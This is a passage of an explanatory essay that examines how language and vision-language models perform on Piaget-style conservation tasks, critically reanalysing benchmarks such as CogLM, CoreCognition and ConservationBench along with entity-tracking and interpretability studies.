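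Varying the size of the change can measure partial understanding. An experimenter could remove one, two, three or more coins while spreading a row and plot how often the model answers "fewer". A steep curve would mean that its answers depend closely on the number removed, and the point where the curve passes 50% would reflect its criterion for answering "fewer". Dong and colleagues fitted such curves to their tool questions and found that models responded to whether a tool helped or harmed but hardly at all to how much, which a single accuracy figure would have hidden.

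A shallow curve must be interpreted carefully, though. A model that detects when five coins are missing, but not when one is, may reason well about number but have poor vision. Asking it to count the coins in each picture separately would help distinguish a failure of vision from a failure of reasoning, much as psychologists tried to separate competence from performance in children.

### Is behaviour enough?

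Some researchers define understanding in terms of behaviour. Mancoridis and colleagues say that having a concept means sorting every relevant example correctly, and they object that ordinary tests sample too few kinds of example. Li and colleagues likewise credit a model with genuine understanding when it answers both versions of a problem correctly. There are good reasons for this view. Psychologists credit children with conservation because of what the children say and do, and it seems unfair to demand more of a model. It is also unclear what a model would still lack if its answers followed the quantity through every change that anyone could devise.

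Others want evidence about what happens inside the model. *Developmental Transitions* prefers the neural network to the decision tree, although the tree scored higher, because the network came to rely on the transformation, as older children do, while the tree ignored it. Laubrock found that a simple program could read the truth of negated statements from the internal states of every model tested, including several that made poor use of that information in their answers. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the relevant information.

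Information that an outside program can extract from a model's internal states may play no part in the model's reasoning. Researchers test whether it does by changing those states and seeing whether the answer changes, so they still rely on behaviour. Even if the internal states reliably differ between conserving problems and controls, they could reflect either the quantity or what the experimenter did. Researchers need matched pairs to tell which, just as they do to interpret the model's answers.

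How much evidence is enough depends on the claim. Good behavioural controls can justify saying that a model conserves number for rows of up to twenty coins, which may be all a user needs. They give less support to predictions about clay, or about rows laid out in untested ways. We can predict that the decision tree will fail with the four coins and the six by reading its rules, but not from its perfect score. A large language model has billions of connection strengths and no such list of rules to read. Outside researchers usually cannot inspect the internal states of commercial models, so they have to get their evidence from better-designed problems.

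## Conservation problems given in words

When a conservation task consists only of words, poor vision can't explain a wrong answer. Suppose two identical glasses hold the same amount of water, and Ben pours all the water from one into a taller, narrower glass. Does the narrow glass now hold more water than the glass he left alone, less, or the same amount?

Unlike a child watching the pouring, someone reading about Ben sees no water. The word "taller" may suggest "more", but probably much less strongly than the sight of the water does. If Houdé and Borst are right that children struggle mainly to hold back a misleading first impression, the written problem leaves out much of what makes the task hard.

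A written description also leaves less to work out, because the writer has already decided which changes matter. A child watching the pouring has to pick these out from many visible changes. Knowing what the verbs mean is nearly enough to answer the written problem, since "pours all the water" means that the whole amount went across, and "spreads out the coins" means that the coins moved and nothing else happened to them.

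A model may not even need the verbs, because its training data may include the problem itself, from a study guide such as Simply Psychology's *Conservation In Psychology* or a textbook caption such as Macmillan's *Piaget’s Conservation Task*. Developers rarely publish their training text in full, so outsiders usually can't check whether a particular model was trained on these pages. But Prunty, O’Flynn and colleagues warn in *INTUIT* that training data often includes tests from the psychological literature.

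Like conservation, some other tasks lose their pictures and objects when they are adapted for language models. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) notes that tests of how children reason about other people's beliefs usually use picture books, while most tests of the same ability in language models use only text.

A correct answer to the problem about Ben therefore shows that the model can produce the accepted fact when a description calls for it, which some early models could not do. It doesn't show that the model worked out the effect of the pouring, or that it would answer correctly if shown a misleading picture. A wrong answer is more informative, since the text contains all the information needed and the right answer is common knowledge.

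### CogLM and its 20-year-old

*CogLM* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) was the first large test of this kind and is now mainly of historical interest. More than 20 people with backgrounds in psychology or artificial intelligence wrote its 1,220 multiple-choice questions, which cover ten abilities from Piaget's theory. The writers studied the theory, passed an exam on it and checked one another's questions. Of the 1,220 questions, 110 are on conservation, with about three options each on average. One question is what happens to the total mass of a stone when someone cuts it in two, and the correct answer is "No change".

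The researchers adjusted the scores for guessing. On a question with *k* options, a correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong answer lost 1/(*k* − 1) points, so random guessing averaged zero. The table shows the adjusted scores, as percentages, for the largest model from each family and for human adults.

| Ability | OPT 6.7B | Llama-2-chat 70B | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
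| Knowing that hidden objects still exist | −4.0 | 52.1 | 92.0 | 96.0 | 100.0 |
| Early representation | 64.2 | 96.2 | 97.3 | 97.3 | 98.0 |
| Using symbols | 41.1 | 78.5 | 90.6 | 96.0 | 96.1 |
| Empathy | −3.0 | 66.2 | 85.5 | 90.3 | 84.2 |
| Conservation | 13.5 | 68.4 | 65.9 | 90.4 | 98.2 |
| Induction | 10.6 | 65.3 | 64.0 | 78.7 | 91.6 |
| Reversibility | 20.1 | 44.0 | 61.3 | 78.7 | 92.0 |
| Deduction from assumptions | −0.8 | 15.2 | 27.5 | 99.4 | 100.0 |
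| Relations between statements | −0.5 | 40.0 | 49.0 | 61.0 | 82.0 |
| Planning | 14.2 | 20.6 | 6.7 | 59.4 | 95.6 |
| All ten | 15.5 | 54.6 | 64.0 | 84.7 | 93.7 |

GPT-4's 90.4 on conservation corresponds to about 94% of questions right, or roughly seven mistakes in 110. (The Llama-2 figures may contain an error. The paper's full results give the 70B chat model and its untuned counterpart identical scores on every ability, although the text reports that the chat model did far better.)

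Wang and colleagues also gave a sample of the questions to people aged 6 to 20. They received 207 completed questionnaires and kept 141, discarding those that took less than ten minutes. Older participants scored higher, with a correlation of about 0.74. The researchers then fitted a formula that predicts age from the scores for Piaget's four stages. For GPT-4, it predicted an age of 20.

We can learn very little about conservation from this figure, because conservation is one of three abilities in its stage and carries only about 6% of the formula's total weight. The averaging also hides that GPT-4 scored higher than the adults on empathy but 36 points lower on planning, a combination that is probably rare among 20-year-olds.

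Wang and colleagues do not describe any matched conservation questions in which the quantity changes. A model could therefore score well by favouring the answer "no change". The vision-language models that Luo and colleagues tested similarly favoured "the same".

The scores of weak models also depended on how the researchers collected answers. OPT-125M, a very small model, scored 16.2 on conservation when they compared the probabilities it assigned to the full text of each option, but −18.0, which is worse than guessing, when they used the option letters.

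In another experiment, the researchers told GPT-3.5-Turbo to imagine being a child who thinks that changing an object's shape may change its mass or volume. The model's conservation score fell, which they interpreted as the ability being erased. But a model can only play a child who fails the task if it has some information about how such children answer. GPT-3.5-Turbo could evidently give either the adult's answer or the child's, depending on the instructions.

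### Spilling some of the water

*BabyReasoningBench* (Dhole, 2026) includes a written version of the naughty teddy bear experiment among its 19 tasks from developmental psychology. GPT-5.2 wrote one question for each task and then ten variants of it. Dhole gave the questions to two tiny models, trained on 10 million and 100 million words of text that included speech to children. The model trained on 10 million words got all 11 conservation questions right, while the one trained on 100 million got only 6 right.

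The smaller model probably did better because of something in the wording of the correct options, since training on ten times as much text is unlikely to have made a model lose a concept. The 11 questions all came from one original, so they test little more than a single problem.

Dhole calls most such tasks trivial for frontier models, the most capable ones available, but did not test any. This is probably true of the classic wording, given how well GPT-4 did on CogLM. Altered versions would be more revealing, but nobody seems to have published the newest models' scores on a written conservation test that includes them. For the problem about Ben, a set might look like this:

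| What Ben does with the water from his glass | Narrow glass, compared with the untouched one |
|---|---|
| Pours all of it into the narrow glass | The same |
| Pours it, but some runs onto the table | Less |
| Drinks a mouthful and pours in the rest | Less |
| Pours in all of it and adds a splash from the tap | More |
| Knocks over some milk, then pours in all of the water | The same |
| Spills a spoonful while pouring, then adds a spoonful from the tap | The same |

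The last two versions are meant to detect a model that has learned to answer "less" whenever something spills. But "some runs onto the table" indicates its answer about as plainly as "pours" does. A harder version would say only that Ben had to wipe the table afterwards, so the reader would have to infer the spill.

Prunty and colleagues built their stories in a similar way. In one, someone either gently sets down a glass ornament or drops it, and the rest of the story and the answer options stay the same. Some versions also explain that the ornament is fragile, while others add a distracting remark. They tested 147 people and four older OpenAI models. On stories that needed a single inference, GPT-4o was about 3 percentage points less accurate than people. The smaller GPT-4o-mini was about 9 points behind people on the control versions and fell a further 12 points behind when the inference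 was needed.

Results on famous puzzles suggest how models might handle a familiar conservation story. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested 11 leading models on 25 well-known logic puzzles and 149 altered versions. The models were nearly perfect on the originals but did significantly worse than people on the altered versions, sometimes giving the memorised solution when it no longer fitted. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) rewrote 97 puzzles to make the answers obvious. Every model did much better on the original, harder puzzles.

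Newer models still show some of this tendency. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) gave nine of them genuine riddles and questions that sounded like riddles but had literal answers. The models looked for a trick in about half of the literal questions, and they were less accurate on the literal questions than on the genuine riddles.

These results suggest that a familiar opening could lead a model to answer "the same" even though Ben has drunk some of the water. They don't show that current models would make this mistake. Removing a mouthful of water is a much simpler change than adding a condition to a logic puzzle, and a riddle, unlike a story about pouring, leads readers to look for a trick.

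### Keeping track of boxes

To answer the altered problems, a model has to follow what each action does to the contents of each glass. Researchers call this ability "entity tracking" or "state tracking" and have studied it much more thoroughly than written conservation. The best-known test, from Kim and Schuster's *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (2023), describes seven boxes and their contents, then lists up to 12 operations that put objects in, take them out or move them between boxes. The model then has to complete a sentence such as "Box 1 contains".

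Here is a smaller example with four boxes:

| Text | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 | Box 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening description | key | cup, ball | empty | hat |
| Put the spoon into Box 1 | key, spoon | cup, ball | empty | hat |
| Move the cup from Box 2 to Box 3 | key, spoon | ball | cup | hat |
| Remove the key from Box 1 | spoon | ball | cup | hat |

The correct completion for Box 1 is "the spoon". A model that only copied the opening description would output "the key", but would still complete Box 4 correctly. Box 4 resembles a conserving problem because its contents are the same at the end as at the start, while the other three boxes resemble non-conserving controls. Kim and Schuster therefore reported accuracy by the number of operations affecting a box, and separated boxes whose contents had changed from those that still held the same contents.

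This separation showed that Flan-T5, a Google model, mostly repeated the opening description, so it was almost always right about unchanged boxes and almost always wrong about changed ones. The original GPT-3 did much the same. One version of GPT-3.5 did better. After seven operations had changed a box's contents, it still listed them exactly in more than a quarter of cases. Its training had included a lot of computer code, and a follow-up, *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024), also found that training on code helps. This may be because writing a program requires keeping track of what each variable currently holds.

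In the original task, each instruction names the object, so a model can search the text for the last mention of the cup. *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* (2024) describes a later version that is closer to pouring, with instructions such as "Move the contents of Box B to Box F". The model has to track what was in Box B, just as a reader has to track how much water was in the glass that Ben emptied.

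More recent models can track objects through ordinary stories better than people can, at least under time pressure. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, recruited 48 people to read short stories about characters carrying objects from place to place. People correctly recalled where an object ended up 87% of the time when there was one object that stayed put, but only 65% of the time when there were three objects with interleaved movements. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, with about 70 billion parameters each, stayed near 100%. Smaller models also did well. Replacing the objects with invented words or implausible things made little difference, so the models were not just guessing where such objects usually go.

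People had at most 40 seconds to read each story and then answered a question about it, whereas a model has access to every word when it answers. Kim and Schuster had already suggested letting people reread the text to make such comparisons fair. They themselves had no trouble with their boxes task when they could reread it.

The newest models still fail when the sequence is long and the updates are of certain kinds. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts updates into four levels of difficulty, which are easy to picture with jars of coins:

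- A jar gets its coins once and nobody touches it again.
- Someone empties the jar and puts in four coins, so the old number no longer matters.
- Someone adds two coins, so the new number depends on the old one.
- Someone swaps the contents of two jars.

Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two versions of GPT-6 did well on the first two levels. On the last two, their performance fell to chance when the problem was between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens long (a token is a word or a fragment of one).

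Adding a coin to a row is an update of the third kind, but a conservation problem usually has only one or two updates and fits in a short paragraph. Failure after thousands of updates is therefore poor evidence that these models would get the problem about Ben's water wrong, though it limits how far anyone can generalise from success on short problems.

Asking a model to show its working, as Piaget asked children for reasons, is only of limited help, because a model can make a mistake in its reasoning and still answer correctly. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (2026) gave models problems of 5 to 50 steps and compared their written reasoning with the correct steps. In 14.5% of the correct answers, the reasoning contained at least one wrong step.

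### Reading the state from inside the model

Researchers can also look for the tracked state in the model's internal activity. A language model computes a long list of numbers for each token at each of its layers, or stages of processing. Researchers can record these numbers for many boxes problems and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from them whether the spoon is in Box 1. If the probe is accurate on new problems, the numbers contain that information in an easily readable form.

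The first results were misleading because most of the test cases were trivial. In 2021, Belinda Li and colleagues probed models that had processed descriptions of seven beakers of coloured liquid and instructions to pour, mix or drain them. The probe was correct on 75% to 76% of the items tested. Kim and Schuster later reanalysed the beaker results and found that in 87.6% of cases, the beaker either ended in its starting state or ended up empty. The probe was 86.8% accurate on these cases but only 3.1% accurate on the rest, which required combining the starting contents with later changes.

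Even an accurate probe may detect something the model doesn't use, and *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) warns that high scores often come from superficial cues in the text.

Researchers therefore also alter the model's internal activity, for example by activation patching, which *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains. They run the model on two problems that differ in one early step and have different answers, then copy some of the internal activity from the first run into the second. If the model now gives the first problem's answer, the copied activity carried something that the answer depends on.

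Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, combined probes with interventions on the boxes task. They first tested whether CodeLlama-13B keeps a running record of all the boxes. At the end of the text, probes for the location of each mentioned object were less than 30% accurate. Probes for whether an object was in the box named in the question were nearly 90% accurate, where chance was about 50%. The model apparently gathered the relevant facts once it reached the question, rather than updating a record of every box as the text went along.

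The researchers then studied how the model handles "remove". Probes could detect the removal in the model's activity at two parts of the instruction, the object's name and the box number. Erasing this signal at the object's name often made the model list the object again, but erasing it at the box number did not. The model was marking the object as gone without regard to which box it had left.

This shortcut always works in the original task, where no two boxes contain the same kind of object. Tang and colleagues worked out where it should fail and wrote new problems to check. The table shows how often each model wrongly left out the object.

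| New problem | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text says to remove the hat from a box that doesn't contain it | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes each contain a pill, and someone removes one pill | 56% | 27% |
| Someone removes the peach and later puts it in another box | 62% | 1% |

The first problem is a little unfair, because a sensible reader might assume the writer got the box number wrong. The second problem doesn't have this flaw. For these two problems, cancelling the removal signal restored the missing object in 59% to 74% of the failures, which is good evidence that the signal was causing them.

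A similar shortcut would produce an odd error on conservation problems. Suppose Ben spills some water from the left glass and the question is whether the right glass holds as much as before. A model that linked the loss to "water" in general, rather than to the left glass, might answer "less". Both of these models are old, and newer ones may not use the same shortcut, but the problem would be easy to add to a written test.

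A probe for conserved quantity would have to predict whether the narrow glass holds more than, less than or as much as the untouched one. Its training problems would need to include some in which someone replaces the spilled liquid and some in which something else spills, or the probe could succeed by detecting the word "spills". It should also work on materials and verbs that were not in its training problems, such as "clay" and "flatten". Given the beaker results, researchers should report its accuracy separately for changed and unchanged amounts.

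An intervention would then have to show that the model uses this information. Copying the relevant activity from a problem with a spill into one without a spill should change the answer from "the same" to "less". But this could also happen if the copied activity encoded only the word "less" and not the amount of water. A good check would be to repeat the intervention and ask a different question, such as whether the water would reach its old level if Ben poured it back into the first glass. If the activity represents the amount of water, the answer should change from yes to no, while answers about the colour of the water or the shape of the glass should not change.

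## Conservation tests with pictures and video

Pictures and video include the misleading appearance that written conservation problems leave out. They also make wrong answers harder to interpret, because a model may reason well but miscount the coins in an image. Overlapping teams of researchers have built three such tests, ConserveBench, CoreCognition and ConservationBench, and models have appeared less capable as the controls have improved.

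### GPT-4o and the denser row

ConserveBench has 365 items. Some show a model three images of an amount before, during and after a transformation. In others, the model has to compare two rows or two straws in a single picture, laid out as they would be at the end of the task. Luo and colleagues tested three OpenAI models and two open models, CogVLM2 and BLIP2. No model scored above 38% overall. GPT-4o got 97.44% of the items with a transformation right, but only 31.22% of the single pictures and 22.11% of the 95 single pictures about number.

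Luo and colleagues concluded that the models understand conservation, including that a change can be undone, but do not understand "more" and "less". This would be an odd combination, because someone who doesn't know what "more" means can hardly know that pouring water doesn't make more of it.

The high score has a simpler explanation. The quantity stayed the same in every item with a transformation, so a program that printed "the same" whenever it received three images would have scored 100%. The score also seems to rest on few items. An overall result of about 38% is possible only if roughly a tenth of the items showed a transformation, so GPT-4o probably got 38 of 39 such items right (97.44%).

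GPT-4o did not answer "the same" to everything, though. It was right on only 21 of the 95 single pictures that tested number, and "the same" was presumably correct for many of them, because they had the format of the last image in the sequence, where one row is spread out and the numbers are equal. Perhaps the three images and the accompanying text about a continuous process were recognisable as Piaget's experiment and prompted the textbook answer, while a single picture of coins did not.

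Whenever GPT-4o was wrong on those pictures, it chose the shorter, denser row, whereas young children usually choose the longer one. Luo and colleagues call this a "dense-equals-more" strategy and think it points to a different mechanism from the one in people. Children can give this answer too. Per, one of Piaget's interviewees, picked the shorter row of sweets because it was "a little bundle", and Shultz's networks went through a phase of relying on density. But children waver, while GPT-4o did not, and bad counting alone would sometimes have led it to choose the longer row.

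At least two things could explain why GPT-4o chose the more crowded row. The part of the model that processes images may register a crowded row as containing more, or the model may have learned from texts about Piaget that the longer row is a trap. Pictures of scattered dots, which look nothing like Piaget's task, could help separate these explanations. If the model still chose the more crowded group, the problem would more likely lie in its vision. Luo and colleagues did not test people on the items, but they list doing so as a priority for later work.

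### CoreCognition and the order of abilities

CoreCognition covers 12 abilities with 1,503 questions, at least 95 for each. Li and colleagues chose abilities from three of Piaget's stages, from knowing that hidden objects still exist to working out how a machine moves. Annotators wrote 5 to 10 example scenarios for each ability and turned them into questions with photographs, sequences of images or video. The researchers tested 230 models with 11 different prompts. The table gives some of the scores as percentages.

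| Ability | People | GPT-4o | o1 | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing that hidden objects still exist | 88.10 | 52.86 | 57.03 | 43.38 | 32.43 |
| Taking another viewpoint | 91.99 | 43.06 | 55.21 | 28.91 | 34.17 |
| Conservation | 88.89 | 69.97 | 78.38 | 81.68 | 46.55 |
| Understanding intentions | 81.98 | 85.20 | 87.54 | 80.45 | 72.98 |
| Mechanical reasoning | 87.72 | 77.51 | 85.13 | 85.66 | 69.00 |
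| Using tools | 91.87 | 96.91 | 98.16 | 97.96 | 97.96 |
| Average of all 12 | 86.98 | 69.25 | 74.91 | 68.29 | 61.92 |

The conservation scores are hard to interpret. ConserveBench was developed from CoreCognition's 121 conservation tasks, so those tasks presumably had the same weakness. If so, a model could have scored 70% through some mixture of answering "the same" to sequences and misjudging single pictures. People scored 88.89%, which is also low for a task that most eight-year-olds pass. Li and colleagues made the questions harder than the ones psychologists give children, reasoning that the models know as much as well-educated adults.

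Li and colleagues' main finding is that people did about equally well at every stage, while the models did best on the abilities that Piaget's theory places last. They attribute this to missing "core knowledge", the basic understanding of objects, space and people that children have from an early age. They argue that if a model can explain a machine but loses track of a ball under a cup, it probably relies on shortcuts to explain the machine.

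The trend depends partly on how Li and colleagues assigned abilities to stages. They placed tool use and understanding intentions in the last stage, which begins at about 11 or 12. But toddlers use spoons, and one study they cite found that ten-month-old babies infer how much someone values a goal. Tool use and understanding intentions are among the abilities on which models do best, so moving them to an earlier stage would weaken the trend considerably. The rise isn't steady either. GPT-4o averages about 71% on the five abilities of infancy, 57% on the four of the concrete operational stage (including conservation) and 87% on the three of the last stage.

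The format of the questions could also affect the results. Asking which tool would drive in a nail takes only one photograph, but asking where a ball is after cups have moved takes many frames. Li and colleagues separately analysed models that accept single images, several images and video, and found the same general pattern in each group. The extra difficulty of video therefore does not fully explain the pattern, although the single-image set had fewer than ten questions about hidden objects.

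Larger models did better on most abilities, but size helped significantly less with conservation and six other early abilities than with the abilities of the last stage. Models trained to reason at length before answering were no better at conservation than similar models without that training. The most effective prompt described the concept behind the question and raised average accuracy across all 12 abilities by more than 6 percentage points. This suggests that models sometimes had relevant information that they didn't use when given the question alone.

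### Turning the answers round

In Concept Hacking, Li and colleagues altered pictures to reverse the right answer, which should avoid some of CoreCognition's weaknesses. One original picture shows a bridge of constant width that seems to narrow as it runs out to sea, but only because of perspective. In the altered picture, the bridge actually narrows.

Some models, including GPT-4o, did well on the original tasks but worse than chance on the altered versions, as if they had learned the usual answer. Others did the opposite, and Li and colleagues count these models as lacking the concept. Most models scored above chance on both sets but below people, and almost none did equally well on the two. Size did not predict which pattern a model showed.

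GPT-4o's explanations support the idea that it was relying on familiar answers. When shown the bridge that really narrowed, it explained that converging lines create an illusion of decreasing width, which is a good explanation of the original picture but not of this one. A model might make a similar mistake with a conservation film, correctly explaining that pouring leaves the amount unchanged but missing that somebody left half the water behind.

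Concept Hacking provides little direct evidence about conservation. Its 45 pairs are spread over many abilities, and if they were divided evenly among all 12, each would have fewer than four. A larger set of paired conservation problems was the obvious next step.

### ConservationBench

ConservationBench has 192 videos in which the quantity stays the same and 192 controls in which it changes. Each set has 48 videos for each of coins, straws, liquid and playdough. The rows of coins start with three to eight coins. Luo and colleagues combined each video with five numbers of frames, three ways of choosing the frames and four wordings of the prompt, which gave 23,040 questions, and tested 112 models on them. Six people answered a sample of 864 questions with the same images and text, after the researchers excluded a seventh who seemed not to be paying attention.

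The table gives the results for people and some of the models, as percentages. The last column is the lowest sensitivity (*d′*) compatible with the two scores, calculated here by treating every answer as either "the same" or "changed".

| | Conserving films | Controls | Average | Pair score | Lowest *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.55 | 98.15 | 98.35 | 96.72 | 4.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.33 | 43.88 | 69.11 | 41.20 | 1.43 |
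| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision | 82.99 | 46.42 | 64.71 | 38.22 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 91.48 | 35.82 | 63.65 | 33.14 | 1.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.43 | 45.39 | 60.41 | 37.23 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 64.57 | 52.06 | 58.31 | 31.15 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct | 89.69 | 21.98 | 55.83 | 17.32 | 0.49 |
| InternVL-3.5-1B-MPO | 96.39 | 2.46 | 49.42 | 1.60 | −0.17 |

InternVL-3.5-1B-MPO, the smallest model in the table, beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on the films in which the quantity stayed the same. It would have looked like the best of these models on Piaget's original task, but the controls show that it answered "the same" almost regardless of what happened.

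Across all 112 models, scores on the conserving films and the controls correlated at −0.51, so models that did better on one tended to do worse on the other. Luo and colleagues take this as evidence that models rely on a default instead of reasoning about the transformation. If models differ mainly in how readily they answer "the same", the two scores should be negatively correlated. But a correlation across the group is little evidence about any one model. More than half of the models also belong to a single family, InternVL, so they are far from 112 independent cases.

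### How badly did the best models do?

Luo and colleagues conclude that current models "cannot" reason about physical transformation, partly because only three of the 112 had pair scores above what they call the chance level of 33.3%. But random guessing gives a pair score of 11.1%, and 27 models scored above that.

A model that ignores the film can have a slightly higher expected score than this, up to 12.5% for coins and straws if the upper and lower ones are the correct answer equally often in the controls. The controls for liquid and playdough are easier to guess because some of the material always stays behind, so "less" is always right. On these, a model that answered "the same" half the time and "less" the other half would have an expected pair score of 25%. Averaged over the four quantities, the highest expected score for a model that ignores the film is about 18.8%.

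Fifteen models scored above this ceiling, three of them only slightly. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored more than twice the ceiling, so something in the films was affecting its answers.

Gemini's *d′* of at least 1.43 also indicates real sensitivity. This is a minimum because the published scores don't separate two kinds of mistake on the controls, answering "the same" and noticing a change but getting its direction wrong. If nearly all of Gemini's mistakes were "the same" answers, its criterion was about 0.87, a strong bias against reporting a change. With the same sensitivity and no bias, it would have classified about 76% of both the conserving films and the controls correctly. This is better than its actual average of 69% but far below people's performance, so the bias accounts for only part of the gap.

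Gemini may also have been responding to something other than quantity. A model could answer all the coin controls correctly by judging length, and the liquid and playdough controls show leftovers. Noticing leftovers is a valid way to detect a loss, but a model might only have learned to associate them with the answer "less". ConservationBench has no videos in which the experimenter removes a coin while spreading the row, or leaves some liquid behind and tops up the second glass from a jug. Such videos would show whether the best models were tracking quantity.

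Larger models did better on the controls, where size explained 24% of the variation in accuracy, but size had almost no relation to accuracy on the conserving films (2%). This pattern is consistent with a modest gain in sensitivity, a more encouraging reading than that of Luo and colleagues, who say that scale seems to amplify a bias towards answering that the quantity changed. That bias alone should have made larger models less accurate on the conserving films.

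### Blank pictures and missing pictures

The runs with blank images and with no images help show where the preference for "the same" came from. The table gives the share of "the same" answers in each run, grouped by how the models answered with the film.

| Answer with the film | "The same" with blank images | "The same" with text only |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 85.7% | 73.7% |
| More | 71.5% | 69.1% |
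| Less | 75.4% | 68.2% |

The wording of the question alone made models favour "the same", and blank images made the preference stronger. Models that did better on the conserving films also tended to choose "the same" more often for the blank images. Luo and colleagues report this correlation as 0.578 in one place and 0.678 in another. With text alone, the correlation was 0.475. All three figures support their view that high scores on the conserving films came largely from a default answer.

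They also argue that seeing the film made models worse, since accuracy on conserving problems was about 60% with the film and 85.7% with blank images. These figures are not directly comparable. A blank image is identical for a conserving film and its control, so the rows of the table must reflect the models' own earlier answers rather than what happened to the quantity. The 85.7% covers only the questions to which a model had earlier answered "the same". Over all questions, the rate must lie between about 72% and 86%. This is still higher than 60%, so the films did make models less likely to give the correct answer on conserving problems.

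The films may still have given the models useful information. Someone who expects the amount to stay the same and then watches a blurry film of the pouring will sometimes suspect a change that didn't happen, but they should suspect one more often when some of the liquid really has stayed behind. Comparing how far the share of "the same" answers fell on the conserving films and on the controls shows whether the films were informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "the same" for 94% of the conserving films and at most 56% of the controls.

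When ten models could also answer "I don't know", the correlations were similar, at 0.591 for blank images and 0.362 for text alone. Luo and colleagues report *p* below 0.0001 for both, but correlations of that size among only ten models would not be significant. The analysis must have counted several results from each model, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

### Captions, prompts and extra frames

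A model that fails on a film may have misperceived the film or reasoned badly about it. Luo and colleagues tried to separate these causes by giving 12 models a written caption of each film, with or without the frames. Qwen2.5-VL-72B was instructed not to reveal the answer in the captions it wrote, and people checked them.

Even with captions, models did much better on one type of problem than the other. For coins and straws, they still tended to answer "the same" and got very few controls right. For liquid and playdough, the preference reversed, and models got fewer than 5% of the conserving problems right but about 68% to 80% of the controls. Luo and colleagues suggest that a description of continuous change prompts models to answer that the amount has changed. They conclude that the models fail at physical reasoning, not just at vision.

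This is doubtful, because a caption is useful only if it mentions what matters. "Someone pours orange liquid into a wider glass, where it stands lower" omits whether any liquid stayed behind. The model that wrote the captions had a pair score of only 17% on the films, so it may often have missed the extra coin or the leftover liquid. Even GPT-4 did well on CogLM's written conservation questions, so these 12 models probably didn't fail because they didn't know that pouring preserves the amount. Luo and colleagues don't report whether people could answer from the captions alone. If people couldn't, the models' failure with captions would show nothing about their reasoning.

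Changing the prompt made little difference:

- Telling models that the images showed a continuous process helped slightly with coins and straws, compared with simply asking the question.
- Asking models to describe what happened before answering made them worse on coins and straws.
- Neither instruction had a reliable effect for liquid and playdough.
- Adding a definition of conservation left 12 models with 68% to 86% on the conserving films, depending on the quantity, and 1% to 13% on the controls.

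The last result is not surprising, because the definition stated that quantities stay the same when appearances change, which is the answer the models already tended to give. A fairer version would add that quantities change when someone adds or removes material, and would include an instruction to check for this.

More frames did not reliably improve the models' performance. The only significant difference was for liquid and playdough, where models did better with seven frames than with nine, and it is hard to see why fewer frames would help except by chance. The researchers also had 18 people, and separately a program, select the most informative frames. For liquid and playdough, models did better with evenly spaced frames than with either selection. Restricting the analysis to the 15 best models gave similar results. People got nearly everything right with the same frames, so the frames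 generally contained enough information.

A model can fail even after noticing the relevant fact, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did with a control film in which someone left part of an orange liquid in the first glass. In its explanation, the model compared the levels frame by frame and noted that both glasses contained liquid at the end, "suggesting the original liquid was divided between them". If so, the second glass must have held less than the first one did originally. But the model judged that the two levels looked alike and answered that the amounts were the same. Better vision might have prevented this error by making the levels easier to compare, but the model might also have avoided it by inferring from the liquid in both glasses that the amounts differed.

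### A look inside one model

Luo and colleagues also examined how Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a small open model, reached its answers on the controls. They first measured its confidence by comparing the probability it gave its chosen answer with that of the runner-up. The model was substantially more confident when it wrongly answered "the same" than when it correctly reported a change, so it was not falling back on "the same" when unsure. It showed no sign of the doubt that De Neys and colleagues found in children who failed, although their study made a different comparison.

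The researchers then measured attention, which is how much weight a model gives to each part of its input as it predicts the next word. When the model wrongly answered "the same", it gave more weight to the first frame and less to later frames than when it answered correctly. The difference was largest in the late layers, close to where the model produces its answer. It did not appear with other kinds of error. The first frame of a coin film shows two equal rows, so a model that relied on it would answer "the same" whatever happened next.

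This explanation is plausible but unproven. The model might arrive at "the same" for some other reason, then give weight to the first frame because it fits that answer. Changing the model's activity could test which comes first. If reducing the weight on the first frame made the model detect more added coins, without making it report changes in conserving films, the first frame would be a cause of the errors. Luo and colleagues call the analysis preliminary and plan to run such tests on more models.

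### Would training help?

Luo and colleagues argue that even training a model on examples like these "is unlikely to resolve this underlying issue". They think most models need a different design, because current ones were built to recognise what is in a still image and are poor at combining frames into a record of what happened. They did not test this by training a model on conservation films. Their closest evidence is Cosmos Reason, which still failed most of the controls after its developers had trained it further on physical common sense. It got less than 1% of the coin controls right, 5% for straws, 23% for liquid and 11% for playdough.

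A later experiment with a different task suggests that more specific training can help a good deal. In *FlowBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model sees a picture, reads how an object will move, and answers a question about the scene after the move, such as whether one object will hide another.

This differs from conservation because the questions are about where things end up rather than how much of something there is. But a model can't succeed by assuming nothing changes, because the move changes the correct answer in 73% of the questions about real scenes.

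Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on about 420,000 questions about computer-generated rooms. Its accuracy rose by 29.5 percentage points on new computer-generated scenes and by 16.9 points on photographs of real tabletops, which it had not trained on. On the photographs, it improved greatly at judging which objects would be close together, but its gains in counting did not carry over. Its accuracy at counting nearby objects more than doubled on the generated scenes but fell from 38.2% to 29.5% on the photographs.

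Someone could run the same kind of experiment with conservation by training a model on generated videos of coins, including controls, then testing it on real coins and on liquid. Improvement on real coins alone would count against the claim that training can't help, and improvement on liquid would be better evidence of a general concept.

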